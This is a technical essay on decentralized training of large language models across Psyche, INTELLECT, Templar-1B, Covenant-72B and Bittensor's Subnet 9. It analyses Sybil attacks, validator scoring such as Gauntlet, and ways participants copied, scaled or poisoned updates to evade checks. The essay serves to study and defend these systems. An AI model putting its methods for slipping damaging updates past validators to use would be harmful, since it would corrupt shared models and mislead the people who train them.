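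A run is divided into epochs of, for example, 500 steps each. At the start of an epoch, the coordinator waits until enough machines have joined and downloaded the latest weights. The machines then train and exchange updates, and some save a checkpoint at the end. Owners can leave between epochs without disturbing the run, which should suit people whose chips are temporarily idle. If a machine drops out mid-epoch, the others report it, the coordinator removes it, and the run later trains on the text that machine left unprocessed.

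The random numbers also select witnesses, participants that record whose updates have arrived. A witness compresses its record into a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Several formulas turn each update into positions in the row, and the witness sets those bits to 1. Suppose update A sets bits 2, 7 and 11, and update B sets bits 4, 7 and 13. Update C corresponds to bits 2, 4 and 9. Bit 9 is still 0, so C has not arrived. Update D corresponds to bits 2, 4 and 11. A and B have already set all three, so D seems to have arrived even if it hasn't. Nous accepts these occasional mistakes because the filter is so small. If too few witnesses send in their records, the run pauses.

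A Bloom filter can only help verify the liveness of other machines, although Nous describes witnesses as verifying both "liveness and correctness". The filter shows that a witness reported receiving a particular update. A machine that had done no training could send random values in a correctly formatted file, and an honest witness would record its arrival.

To test correctness, Nous proposed giving the same text to two machines and comparing their updates. Honest machines' updates differ slightly because of rounding and because their copies of the model are never quite identical. Nous therefore wanted to measure how much honest machines normally differ, using several measures together. One is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If one machine sends components 3, 8, 15 and 20 and the other sends 3, 8, 15 and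 27, they share three of five, which gives 0.6. A machine that chose the right components but reversed every sign would still score well if only positions were compared, so the comparison must also cover the values.

Nous wrote that "a practical implementation is still an open problem". Strict limits would punish honest machines, while loose ones would let an attacker push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. Nous did not know how far these pushes could move a model.

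### The whitelist and Consilience 40B

Nous Research had no working test of correctness, so it vetted its contributors. According to *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the test network would begin with whitelisted machines and centrally screened providers, and become permissionless over time. Nous had already used the Psyche software to train a model with 15 billion weights on machines from Oracle, Lambda Labs and other established firms.

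The same announcement calls Psyche censorship-resistant. The blockchain protects the record of a run, but it does not determine who is on a whitelist.

The first run on the test network was Consilience 40B. Nous Research planned to train this 40-billion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as INTELLECT-1 used. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous declared that the run had shown that training at this scale over the internet was possible, and called it the largest distributed pretraining run so far. Nous then turned instead to smaller experiments with data mixtures and to further training of a 36-billion-weight model from ByteDance.

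The announcement gives neither a final token count nor a technical reason for the change, so it does not show whether Consilience failed or reached its target. It also does not mention the promised move to open entry. Nous describes the later runs as having "no human intermediary", but that refers to how the contracts coordinate a run. On this evidence, Psyche had not been shown to be permissionless by the start of 2026.

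### The case for and against vetting

An operator that vets its contributors can put off solving the problem that still held up Psyche's open entry, as Prime Intellect did when it trained a 10-billion-weight model in 2024. A known company also has a reputation to lose, and an operator that deals with each sponsor individually is less likely to admit one party under several names. A vetted run needs no validators, so all its hardware can be used for training.

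Vetting reduces the number of machines that can join. INTELLECT-1 never had more than 112 chips at once, about a tenth of the number that joined SYNTHETIC-2 in three days, but vetting explains only part of that gap because generating text demands much less of a machine than pretraining does. Nearly 60% of the SYNTHETIC-2 chips were also in eight-chip data-centre servers, and a vetted run could have recruited many of their owners. Vetting mostly excludes people with one or two consumer cards, whose machines could not have held INTELLECT-1 or Consilience anyway. The loss of independence may be a greater drawback, because whoever controls the list can refuse a contributor for any reason.

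Vetting also cannot guarantee how an approved owner's machine will behave. An attacker who broke into an approved server in INTELLECT-1 could have used its place in the private network to cancel the work of all the others, as in the earlier example. The operator would probably have noticed the rising loss and returned to a checkpoint, but a subtler change might have stayed in the model. Psyche can limit the damage somewhat by reducing each update to plus and minus signs. A hacked machine then cannot gain influence by sending larger numbers, although it can still send the wrong signs.

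In INTELLECT-2, the harm an attacker could do depended on which machine they controlled. A hacked rollout worker would still have had to get its files past the validators, but a hacked trainer could have published damaged weights with a matching checksum. Workers used this short code to confirm that they had downloaded the weights correctly, so every worker would have accepted the damaged ones. The validators would then have penalised any worker that kept using the undamaged weights.

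Vetting is reasonable for a run with a dozen or so unpaid sponsors, but even then it works better combined with some checks. The INTELLECT-1 team could have limited the size of each update and kept a signed copy to trace damage to its source. Once a network pays contributors and admits hundreds of them, the operator can no longer know them all and has to rely mainly on checks.

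## Sybil attacks: one operator posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party registers many identities to gain reward or influence. In the earlier example, peers A and B made identical uploads. If the same person owned both, this would be a small Sybil attack.

John Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that no large network can rule out such attacks unless it relies on a trusted authority. An identity online is often just a cryptographic key, and one computer can generate thousands of them. Without an authority to vouch for them, two identities can prove that they have different owners only by doing something together that one owner could not do alone. A network can therefore set newcomers a test that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth. Douceur proved that such tests have limits:

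- An owner with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ten participants.
- Everyone has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise one machine can pass under one name, then under another, and so on indefinitely.
- If newcomers can get in because a certain number of existing members vouch for them, an attacker who controls that many members can vouch for any number of fake ones.

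Resource tests could ensure that each identity belongs to a different participant only if all participants had nearly equal resources and took the tests simultaneously, which Douceur considered unrealistic for a large system. Tests that demand substantial resources can still limit how many identities an attacker can present.

### What extra identities can gain

One aim of a Sybil attack is to collect extra rewards. If a network pays for each upload, an owner who submits the same work under five names is paid five times. Exact copies are easy to spot, but *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) considers an attacker who alters each copy slightly so they no longer look alike. Validators on Bittensor try to catch copied work by giving each peer different text and testing whether its update fits that text.

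An operator may also pose as many peers to gain a larger share of the aggregation, the step that combines the peers' updates. Templar-1B gave each of its 15 best-scoring peers a weight of 1/15. It also rescaled their uploads, and Covenant-72B did something similar, so no peer could gain influence by sending larger numbers. This prevents the attack described for INTELLECT-1, in which one node cancelled the work of 13 others. But an operator's influence then depends on how many of the selected peers it runs, and an operator with five of the 15 controls a third of the average.

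An attacker may also want to outvote honest participants, for example to have them banned. Many protocols guarantee correct results as long as fewer than half, or fewer than a third, of the participants are dishonest. As *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) points out, the one-third guarantee assumes a fixed membership. Suppose 20 honest owners and one attacker each have one machine. If the honest owners register one identity each and the attacker registers 21, the attacker controls most of the identities and neither guarantee applies, even though less than 5% of the owners are dishonest.

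Douceur gives a rule of thumb: if each dishonest owner can pass as *g* participants, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of dishonest identities tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of dishonest owners. With φ at one half and *g* at 10, the system tolerates 5% dishonest owners. The more accurate figure is about 9%, because the fake identities also increase the total, but that is still far below half. If *g* has no limit, the guarantee offers no protection.

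### Fees and limited places

Charging for identities makes an attack more expensive, but it does not distinguish one owner with ten identities from ten owners with one each. *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (2019) defines "Sybil cost" as the extra amount the single owner would pay compared with the separate owners. The paper puts this cost at zero for all known permissionless blockchains, and the only way it identifies to raise the cost is to have a trusted third party check who people are.

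Bittensor's *Mining* sets out the network's default rules, which individual subnets can change. To register a key on a subnet, its owner pays a non-refundable fee of between 0.0005 and 100 TAO. The fee rises by 26% with each registration and halves about every 72 minutes. Each key can hold only one place on a subnet, but an owner can register several keys.

The rising registration fee does much more to deter an attacker who registers identities quickly than one who waits. Registering ten identities in quick succession costs about 35 times the starting fee in total. The fee takes 24 minutes to fall back, so an attacker who waits that long between registrations pays roughly the same fee each time. If no one else were registering and the fee started at its minimum, ten identities registered this way would cost about 0.005 TAO.

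The limit on places is a stronger barrier. A subnet has 256 places by default, and validators can take up to 64 of them, according to Bittensor. Once a subnet is full, each newcomer replaces the participant that earns least, so an idle fake identity can soon be removed. New identities are normally protected from removal for about 13.7 hours, which is long enough for an attacker registering one every 24 minutes to build up 34.

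These rules can also hurt honest participants. A newcomer to a full subnet has about half a day to start earning, and established peers earn more than newcomers who do identical work. An attacker could exploit the rules, because each fake registration on a full subnet pushes out another peer, possibly an honest one with modest hardware.

### Stake and reputation

If voting weight is proportional to stake, splitting tokens among ten identities gives an operator no extra weight, because the ten stakes add up to the original one. This protects votes better than a flat fee does, but it gives the most influence to whoever owns the most tokens, and none to someone who has good hardware but no money to lock up.

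Stake also doesn't show how its owner has behaved. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* instead weights votes by each participant's record of useful contributions. In its experiments, this resisted fake identities better than weighting votes by stake or requiring each newcomer to solve a five-second computing puzzle. But new identities started with a reputation of 0.5, so enough of them could still have significant voting power.

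### Proof of hardware

A network can avoid that problem by giving newcomers no influence until they have done a substantial amount of work. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) proposes the following procedure:

1. A newcomer computes gradients on publicly known text and publishes a fingerprint of each one. The other peers leave these gradients out of the average.
2. Randomly chosen peers recompute some of the gradients and compare fingerprints.
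3. After *T* successful checks, the newcomer becomes trusted. Its gradients now count, and it can check others.
4. A single missing or wrong fingerprint gets a peer banned, even after it has become trusted.

Suppose an attacker has one GPU and two identities, and at each step does the work for only one of them, chosen at random with probability *p* for the first. The expected number of identities that become trusted is *p*ᵀ + (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *T* is 10 and *p* is 0.5, this is about 0.002. Putting all the work into one identity gives 1, so splitting the work is a bad strategy.

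The guarantee can then apply to computing power, which an attacker cannot increase just by creating identities. It holds only if dishonest owners control somewhat less than half of that power. The limit is below half because dishonest owners can approve one another's work without checking it and use the time saved to support more identities. A banned attacker can also return by doing another round of honest work. The paper presents the scheme as a heuristic and does not prove that it resists Sybil attacks.

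The procedure is also hard on honest volunteers. They could be banned if their connection fails for one step, and the work they do to earn trust is left out of the model. The procedure also requires fingerprints to match exactly, although different chips round their results differently.

Checking hardware only at entry is easier on volunteers but weaker, because one machine can pass the check repeatedly. It also excludes people whose equipment or location doesn't qualify. Agora had limits on hardware and network delay, and Pluralis' *Requirements* also ruled out Macs, which cannot run the software.

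### Verified accounts

Agora allowed each Hugging Face account at most two active machines. Accounts are free, so the limit excluded few honest people, but an attacker with enough hardware could have filled all 60 places open to outsiders using 30 accounts.

Douceur warned about relying on outside organisations in this way, because they may change their rules for reasons unrelated to the network's security. If Hugging Face made it easier to open accounts in bulk, Agora's limit would weaken without Pluralis changing anything.

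A registry that checks real identities would be much harder to fool. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* describes one for medical data, where the aggregator discards updates from unregistered participants. But such a registry largely returns an open network to a whitelist, since people who lack accepted documents or want to stay anonymous cannot take part. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) adds that admission systems are often inconvenient or open only to invited members, which can slow adoption.

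### One strong peer or ten weak ones

Lidin and colleagues squared Templar-1B's rewards so that owners would combine their GPUs into one strong peer. Their scoring system, Gauntlet, pays peer *p* the following share of the reward, where *s* stands for a peer's score:

$$x_p = \frac{(s_p - s_{\min})^c}{\sum_k (s_k - s_{\min})^c}, \qquad c = 2$$

Whether an owner of ten GPUs gains by combining them depends on how quickly the score rises as a peer adds GPUs.

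Let *r*(*n*) be the score of a peer with *n* GPUs. Assume that the lowest score is zero and that the other peers' scores stay fixed, and let *K* be the sum of those scores after raising each to the power *c*. The owner's share is then:

$$\text{merged: } \frac{r(n)^c}{K + r(n)^c} \qquad\qquad \text{split: } \frac{n\,r(1)^c}{K + n\,r(1)^c}$$

Both fractions have the form *z*/(*K* + *z*), which grows as *z* grows. Merging therefore pays only if *r*(*n*)ᶜ is greater than *n* × *r*(1)ᶜ, which is the same as:

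$$\frac{r(n)}{r(1)} > n^{1/c}$$

For ten GPUs and *c* = 2, the merged peer must score more than √10 (about 3.16) times as much as a single-GPU peer. The table shows an example with two invented score curves, in which a single-GPU peer scores 1 and *K* is 100.

| Score curve | Score with ten GPUs | Reward if merged | Reward if split | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*(*n*) = *n*^0.8 | 6.31 | 28.5% | 9.1% | Merge |
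| *r*(*n*) = *n*^0.3 (strongly diminishing returns) | 2.00 | 3.8% | 9.1% | Split |

In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a peer that trained on twice the usual amount of text earned a clearly higher rating. That result doesn't show what would happen with ten times as much. Returns may well diminish, because each additional passage improves an update less than the one before. Gauntlet's ratings also depend on how peers rank, not on the margin between them, so a peer that already beats the others gains little by widening its lead.

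Whether splitting earns more than merging also depends on the lowest score. If that score were 0.6 in the second row of the table, the merged peer would be 1.4 above it and each small peer 0.4 above it. The ratio would be 3.5, and the owner would earn more by merging. But the owner could then register an eleventh identity that performed badly on purpose. If that identity scored zero, it would earn nothing itself, but splitting would again earn more than merging.

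In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) studied similar formulas for blockchain mining, where rewards depend on computing speed and ten equal machines are exactly ten times as fast as one. In that setting, squaring never makes splitting profitable, but it encourages separate miners to combine. Taking square roots encourages splitting and discourages combining. Among rules that treat all miners alike and always pay out the full reward, only proportional pay makes neither profitable. Gauntlet's scores need not add up as computing speed does, so squaring them does not guarantee the same protection against splitting. Proportional pay would do worse at preventing splits in Gauntlet, because a ten-GPU peer would earn more than ten single-GPU peers only if it scored more than ten times as much as each of them.

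On the first curve in the table, squaring gives the owner of ten GPUs about 40 times as much as the owner of one, or four times as much per GPU. Raising *c* to 4 would lower the threshold for merging from 3.16 to 1.78, but would further widen the gap between large and small owners.

An attacker who cares more about influence than money may still split into several peers. A single peer can hold only one of the 15 places in Templar-1B's average, however good its score. Ten peers ranked in the top 15 would hold two-thirds of the places.

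### How many owners trained Covenant-72B?

Lidin and colleagues counted 70 identities in Covenant-72B and call this a lower bound on the number of participants. They allowed for places on the subnet changing hands, but not for one owner holding several, so there could be fewer than 70 separate people or firms.

Each peer needed eight B200 chips, so the 24 or so peers active in a typical round needed about 200 in all. A single well-funded company could rent that many, so the hardware requirements don't rule out a single operator. One company is unlikely to have run every peer, but the number of peers doesn't show whether a few owners ran most of them.

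Payment records could reveal some shared ownership. On Bittensor, an owner's main key pays the registration fees, and one main key can pay for several identities. A shared main key would be good evidence that identities belong to the same owner. But an owner could hide the connection by creating a separate main key for each identity, so different main keys would prove little.

The uncertainty affects the claim that many independent parties trained Covenant-72B, but not the claim that it was open to anyone who registered. Each round averaged about 17 updates, so an owner who supplied nine would have controlled more than half of the average.

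Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes for Pluralis-8B, but these are machines, not people. The number of machines is also a poor guide to who did most of the work. At one point in May 2026, the run's public dashboard showed 61 nodes, with Pluralis supplying 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%.

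## Scoring a contribution by how much it lowers the loss

Repeating a peer's training to check it takes about as much compute as the training itself. The validators in Templar-1B and Covenant-72B therefore ignored how a peer had produced its update. They applied the update to a copy of the model's weights, ran some text through the result and measured how far the loss fell. Lidin and colleagues built the scoring system Gauntlet around this test, hoping both to catch cheats and to reward peers who found better ways to train.

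Earlier Bittensor projects scored whole models. On Subnet 9, each miner trained its own model and the miner with the best one received the entire reward, which encouraged miners not to share their models, according to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025). Crucible Labs' *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024) describes such contests as pushing miners to build the best model "by any means necessary". Under Gauntlet, peers can still train however they like, but they all have to improve the same model.

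### Testing one update

The score for one peer's update is the loss before applying it minus the loss after:

$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t - \beta \Delta_p, D)$$

Here *L*(θ, *D*) is the loss of a model with weights θ on a sample of text *D*, Δₚ is the pseudo-gradient from peer *p*, and β is the size of the trial step. If the loss is 2.500 before the step and 2.496 after it, the score is 0.004. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

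Lidin and colleagues recommend making the trial step β smaller than α, the step the shared model takes. Every update contains some error from the particular text the peer trained on. Averaging 15 updates cancels much of this error, but the validator tests each update alone. A step's benefit grows in proportion to its length, while the damage from this error grows roughly with the square of its length. Suppose a full step brings a benefit of 0.004 and damage of 0.005. The loss then rises by 0.001, and the update looks harmful. A half step brings a benefit of 0.002 and damage of 0.00125, for a score of 0.00075. In practice, trial steps that were too long often produced negative scores and ranked the same peers inconsistently. However, the paper's pseudocode uses the full step α, so it is unclear which size the live run used.

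The test takes little computation because the validator only runs text through the model, which requires about a third of the computation of training on the same text. The sample can also be much smaller than the text the peer trained on.

### Turning noisy scores into a rating

A single LossScore is a poor measure of a peer. Lidin and colleagues found that a peer that trained the same way in two consecutive rounds could get very different scores. Validators in Templar-1B also had time to compare only five peers per round, so different peers' scores usually came from different rounds.

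Peers in the same round start from the same weights, which makes their order more reliable than their scores. Suppose peer A scores 0.010 and peer B scores 0.008 in one round, and in the next, A scores 0.002 and peer C scores 0.003. C is probably the best of the three because A beat B and lost to C, even though B's raw score is much higher than C's. In Lidin and colleagues' tests, peers that processed more text tended to rank higher within a round.

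Gauntlet turns these rankings into ratings with OpenSkill, a system designed for multiplayer games. OpenSkill stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. After each match, it raises the estimates of players who finished higher than expected and lowers the others. Surprising results change the estimates most, and uncertainty falls as a player completes more matches. In Gauntlet, a match is one round's ranking of the five randomly chosen peers by LossScore, and the resulting rating is called the LossRating.

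The drawback of this stability is delay. With 50 active peers, for example, each would be compared only about once every ten rounds.

### Catching copied work

A copied update would earn the same LossRating as the original, but it adds nothing to the average because averaging helps only when different peers' errors partly cancel. To detect copies, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own text in every round. The peer must train on this text but may also use other text.

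The validator calculates the LossScore on a sample of the assigned text and again on random text. Training on a passage usually lowers the loss on that passage more than on others, so an honest peer's update should lower the loss more on its assigned text than on the random text. A copied update fits the text assigned to the peer who made it and has no particular advantage on the text assigned to the copier.

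One comparison proves little, so the validator maintains a moving average, μ, for each peer:

$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(\text{assigned}) - \text{LossScore}_p(\text{random})\big)$$

The sign is +1 if the update does better on the assigned text and −1 if it does worse. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. A peer that passes 75% of comparisons gets three +1s for every −1, so its μ settles near 0.5. A peer that ignores its assigned text passes about half the time, and its μ settles near 0.

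If γ is 0.9, a copier's μ typically strays about 0.23 either side of zero, so the copier will sometimes look like a mediocre honest peer. Raising γ to 0.99 cuts the typical deviation to about 0.07, but the average then responds more slowly. An honest peer that starts copying would take about 69 comparisons to lose half its μ, compared with seven when γ is 0.9. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar* gives 84 seconds per round for Templar. At that rate, with one comparison every ten rounds, 69 comparisons take about 16 hours.

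The test also detects only whether a peer used its assigned text, not how much work it did. A copier could train briefly on that text and add the result to a stolen update. An owner with two identities could train one update on both identities' texts and upload slightly different versions under each name. That takes as much work as running two honest peers, but the test would score each identity like a peer that had processed twice as much text.

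### Fast checks and the final score

The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of peers. It looks at whether each peer uploaded anything, whether the upload arrived during the short period set for it, and whether the file has the right format. It also checks that the peer's copy of the model is up to date. For this, each peer sends two weights from every tensor (one of the blocks of numbers that make up the model), and the validator compares all *N* of them with its own:

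$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| \theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{peer}} \right|$$

Templar-1B used only the signs of the averaged update, so each weight moved up or down by α every round. Dividing the average gap by α therefore gives a score that roughly counts the rounds a peer has missed, and a peer fails if its score is above 3. The score is too low when a weight moves up in one missed round and down in another. A peer would fail after missing four rounds if every weight always moved in the same direction, and after missing about 15 if the directions were random.

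Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row leave 0.75⁴, or about 32% of it. The validator always includes the current top peers in these checks. A top peer that switched off its machine would therefore lose about two-thirds of its μ in under six minutes, whereas one that kept uploading copies could last for hours. If a peer's μ is already negative, a failed check improves it by moving it closer to zero.

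The final score is the product of the two measures:

$$\text{PeerScore}_p = \mu_p \times \text{LossRating}_p$$

For example, an honest peer with a rating of 30 and a μ of 0.5 scores 15. A copier with the same rating and a μ of 0.02 scores 0.6, too low to compete for a place in the average. The copier may still get paid, because rewards depend on the square of each peer's distance from the lowest score. If the only other peer scores −5, the copier is 5.6 above the lowest score and the honest peer is 20 above it, so the copier receives about 7% of the reward.

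The validator then selects the *G* peers with the highest scores, gives their updates equal weight and leaves out the rest.

### The Templar-1B run

Templar-1B trained a model of 1.2 billion weights for 20,000 rounds, with *G* set to 15. Lidin and colleagues supplied a script that processed about 400,000 tokens per peer per round, though peers could process more. For comparison, they trained a similar model with ordinary data parallelism and AdamW, using 15 simulated peers that each processed exactly 400,000 tokens per round. They also listed published results for a model trained with DeMo, the compression method that Templar-1B used. The scores are percentages.

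| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

Templar-1B and the AdamW model score almost the same on these tests of common sense and basic science. PIQA has fewer than 2,000 questions, so the half-point gap there is about nine answers.

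It is less clear what Templar-1B needed to reach that level. Nobody controlled or measured how many tokens each peer processed, so the model may have seen anywhere from a sixth less text than the AdamW model to two-thirds more. Its loss fell faster during the first half of the run, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that rewards led peers to process more text or tune their settings. That is plausible, but the loss would have fallen in the same way if peers had simply had more time to work at the same pace. They did not run the same peers without Gauntlet, which would have been the most direct way to measure its effect.

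The comparison is also made by round rather than by amount of computation. About 200 GPUs took part, according to Learn Bittensor, while at most 15 updates per round went into the model. The extra updates gave the validator a choice and provided replacements for peers that dropped out, but much of the computation used to produce them was wasted.

Lidin and colleagues tested the ratings separately in a simulation with three peers. One followed the standard procedure, one trained on 800,000 tokens per round, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from outdated weights. The raw scores fluctuated from round to round, but the ratings soon put the peer that trained on more text on top and the outdated one at the bottom. The synchronization check would have passed the outdated peer, because a peer only three rounds behind cannot have a SyncScore above 3.

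None of the simulated peers tried to deceive the validator. The simulation supports Gauntlet as a way to rank peers by how much useful work they do, but it provides no evidence about how Gauntlet handles a peer that mixes copied work with its own or sends updates designed to score well. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious peer may escape detection, and that one bad upload can do damage before the peer's score falls.

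The developers also learned that comparing updates requires everyone to start from the same weights. In an earlier version, peers' and validators' copies could drift apart somewhat, so when an update scored badly, the developers could not easily tell whether the update was poor or the copies differed.

### Changes for Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B used the same basic scheme. Lidin and colleagues write that the validator ran the fast checks on every peer instead of a sample. The validator also rescaled updates relative to their median size.

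Two changes affected the test for copied work. The texts assigned to different peers could now overlap, which makes copying a little easier because a copied update may also fit part of the copier's text. A peer whose update did better on random text than on its own now also received a negative score. If this rule applied to each comparison separately, an honest peer that passed 75% of the time would get a negative score in a quarter of its tests.

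The amount of training data behind each update may have mattered more than either change. With the standard settings, a peer in Covenant-72B trained on about 11.8 million tokens per round, nearly 30 times as many as in Templar-1B. Each passage therefore probably had less effect on the update, and compression then removed most of the update's numbers. Lidin and colleagues do not report how often honest peers passed the test at this scale.

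The synchronization check would also have needed a different scale. SparseLoCo applies the averaged update rather than only its signs, so the gap between two copies of a weight no longer converts directly to a number of missed rounds.

The validator seems to have rejected updates regularly. It left out about 30% of those submitted, but on average it selected fewer than the maximum of 20 per round, so lack of room is unlikely to explain most of the exclusions. Lidin and colleagues attribute them to failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying, but do not say how many fell under each.

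A peer could score low through no fault of its own. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, says the validator sometimes ran out of memory or became unstable in other ways, which could put peers out of step with the model. The company made the validator more robust and revised the rewards to reduce the problem.

### Paying for results instead of checking steps

Gauntlet and TOPLOC handle work from strangers differently. TOPLOC, in INTELLECT-2, checked that a worker had run the prescribed model. Covenant AI takes the same approach in its own reinforcement learning network, where validators confirm that answers came from the correct checkpoint (*grail-v0*). A peer that does something better than the prescribed work fails this kind of check but earns more in Gauntlet.

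Lidin and colleagues consider this the main advantage of paying for results. According to Learn Bittensor, competition on Templar became strong enough that peers running only the default code lost their places on the subnet.

The gains miners make by improving their code may not last. In the 72B run, Covenant AI could usually tell when miners had sped up their training, and it then shortened the time they had to process text. This made the run faster and the estimates of token counts more reliable, but it also removed part of the advantage miners had gained. The team later said that the cost of B200 chips and the price of the token had left miners little room to optimise, and that their performance was no longer improving as it had in smaller runs (TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*).

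A deeper problem is that a LossScore measures the loss immediately after one update, and lowering that loss can conflict with producing a good model at the end of the run. Developers often lower the learning rate near the end of training because the loss then drops quickly, but lowering it too early slows later progress. In a run with many local steps, a peer could use a low rate throughout and score well in each round while holding the model back. Lidin and colleagues suggest that peers in Templar-1B may have tuned their settings "to instantaneously improve loss", and they count this as a success of the incentives. Such tuning would explain Templar-1B's early lead and ordinary final scores, though there are other possible explanations.

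Noisy measurements can also cause a contest to pay for useless changes. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) study open contests that pay for measured improvements to a shared solution. They prove that if the measurements have normally distributed error, any rule that pays for real improvements and never takes money back will also, on average, pay something for changes that do nothing. For example, suppose a useless change measures +1 half the time and −1 the other half. If the contest pays 1 for the first result and nothing for the second, the change earns 0.5 on average. In Zanolini and Le's training runs, a renamed variable was accepted as an improvement on the basis of a single noisy comparison eight times out of 20.

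Luck matters less in Gauntlet than in these contests because its ratings combine many rounds. But like them, it relies on noisy measurements and never charges a peer for a bad update. Zanolini and Le propose charging a fee for every submission, at least as large as the average reward a peer could get by luck. Bittensor charges for registration but not for each upload, so once a copier has registered, another attempt costs it almost nothing. A fee per upload would discourage such attempts, but to set it, the operator would have to know how noisy the scores are, and peers can influence the noise through the updates they send.

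### How peers have gamed Bittensor's training subnets

Accounts of actual cheating are mostly second-hand and short on detail. According to Learn Bittensor, some Templar miners copied uploads from other miners' storage, and Templar responded with the assigned-data test and heavy penalties. Others did good work until they had a high rating, then switched off their machines and kept collecting rewards. The 0.75 penalty addresses this, since a missing upload counts as a failure in every round the validator checks.

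The third was an attack on Christmas Day, though Learn Bittensor does not give the year. Someone sent pseudo-gradients with very large values and disrupted the whole subnet, and the developers spent 48 hours repairing it. Such an update could escape a low score because Gauntlet's published pseudocode uses only the signs of an update when computing the LossScore, so multiplying every value by a thousand leaves the score unchanged. The protection has to come when the updates are averaged, which is where Templar-1B rescaled them.

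Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, summed up the early experience as "Don't fight your miners", according to TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF*. Peers attacked the system or optimised it in ways the team had not expected, so the team tried to design rewards that made useful training the most profitable choice. The owner of another training subnet similarly warns in *SN Owner Design Decision* that miners optimise whatever the network measures, and will train only for the evaluation if it is narrow. Gradients, a Bittensor subnet for automated model training, moved from fighting exploits to running an open competition that pays miners according to how far they beat the others (TAO Daily's *From Exploits to Excellence*). Paying by margin rewards large improvements more than Gauntlet's rankings do, but it also makes a large fake improvement more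 valuable.

After the 72B run, Covenant AI started a contest called Crusades for the fastest training code. TAO Daily reports that miners "broke" the first version within a day, and the team had to relaunch it. The contest should have been easier to protect than Gauntlet, because miners submitted a single file of code, and validators ran it on their own standard hardware and measured how much of the chips' theoretical speed it used.

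TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* explains that the relaunched contest gave the leading miner about 5% of the tokens set aside for miners and destroyed the rest. If the team detected any gaming, it destroyed all of them. The leader was earning roughly $5,000 a day, so this was a substantial deterrent. But it may also have let a rival with no chance of winning cost the leader a day's pay by submitting an obvious cheat.

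## Dividing credit when each machine holds part of the model

Gauntlet's test works because each peer's update covers the whole model. A machine that holds only a few layers can't compute a loss by itself. Miners on Bittensor's Subnet 9 each trained a complete model until 2025, and since then they have trained parts of a shared one.

### Subnet 9's winner-takes-all contest

Scoring was easy under the old rules because validators could compare complete models. Miners trained models with 700 million to 14 billion weights. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* reports that these models beat GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B at predicting text, though GPT-2 was five years old by then.

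The owner of the best model took the whole reward, which gave miners a reason to keep improvements secret. Suppose two miners are level at a loss of 2.50 and one finds a change that lowers its loss to 2.48. It wins everything if it keeps the change secret, but sharing it would make the two level again. This hurt the subnet as a whole, because ten miners with equal hardware would produce ten separate models, each trained with a tenth of the available computing power, and nine of the miners would earn nothing. Each miner also needed enough memory for a complete model.

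In June 2025 Macrocosmos, the company that develops Subnet 9, replaced the contest with a system called IOTA, a form of pipeline parallelism. Several miners hold each group of layers, and the route that text takes through the miners varies from passage to passage.

### Why the final loss does not identify a bad machine

Suppose a passage goes through machines A, B and C in turn, and B sends C random numbers. C does its work correctly, but its input is meaningless, so its output is useless too. The loss at the end shows that something went wrong on the route, but not where.

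Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that a small corruption in an early stage can grow as it passes through later ones. A monitor may detect it only several stages on and flag an honest machine, so the machine at fault can look less suspicious than its neighbours.

A bad machine's errors also spread to other machines before anyone can score its work. If a stage has five equally busy machines and one is bad, a fifth of all passages go through it. The gradients that come back along those routes are also wrong, so honest machines adjust their weights in the wrong direction. In Gauntlet, by contrast, the validator can leave a bad update out of the average.

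A validator could test one machine's layers by combining them with trusted copies of all the other layers. But it would then have to run the whole model, which splitting the model was meant to avoid.

### Secretly repeating a miner's work

IOTA's first answer was to repeat some of the work. A central service, the orchestrator, directs the miners, and validators check them:

1. The orchestrator assigns a new miner to a group of layers. At the next full synchronization, the miner copies the weights and optimizer state of the others in its group.
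2. Miners process text and pass activations forward and gradients back, saving their activations to shared storage.
3. When enough miners have completed a minimum number of batches, the orchestrator tells them to average their weights. It leaves out miners below the minimum.
4. Meanwhile, a validator picks a miner at random, starts from the same weights and repeats its forward and backward passes.
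5. If the results match, the miner earns a score equal to the number of backward passes it completed. The score counts towards its pay for a fixed time and then drops to zero.

The validator compares activations by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The lists (3, 4) and (3.1, 3.9) score 0.9996, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The validator accepts any score above a threshold to allow for hardware noise. The measure ignores size, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) score 1, and a miner that multiplied all its outputs by ten would pass this test. According to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 9 Validating*, the validator also compares the miner's final weights with its own, but the weights could still match if the miner had trained its own layers honestly.

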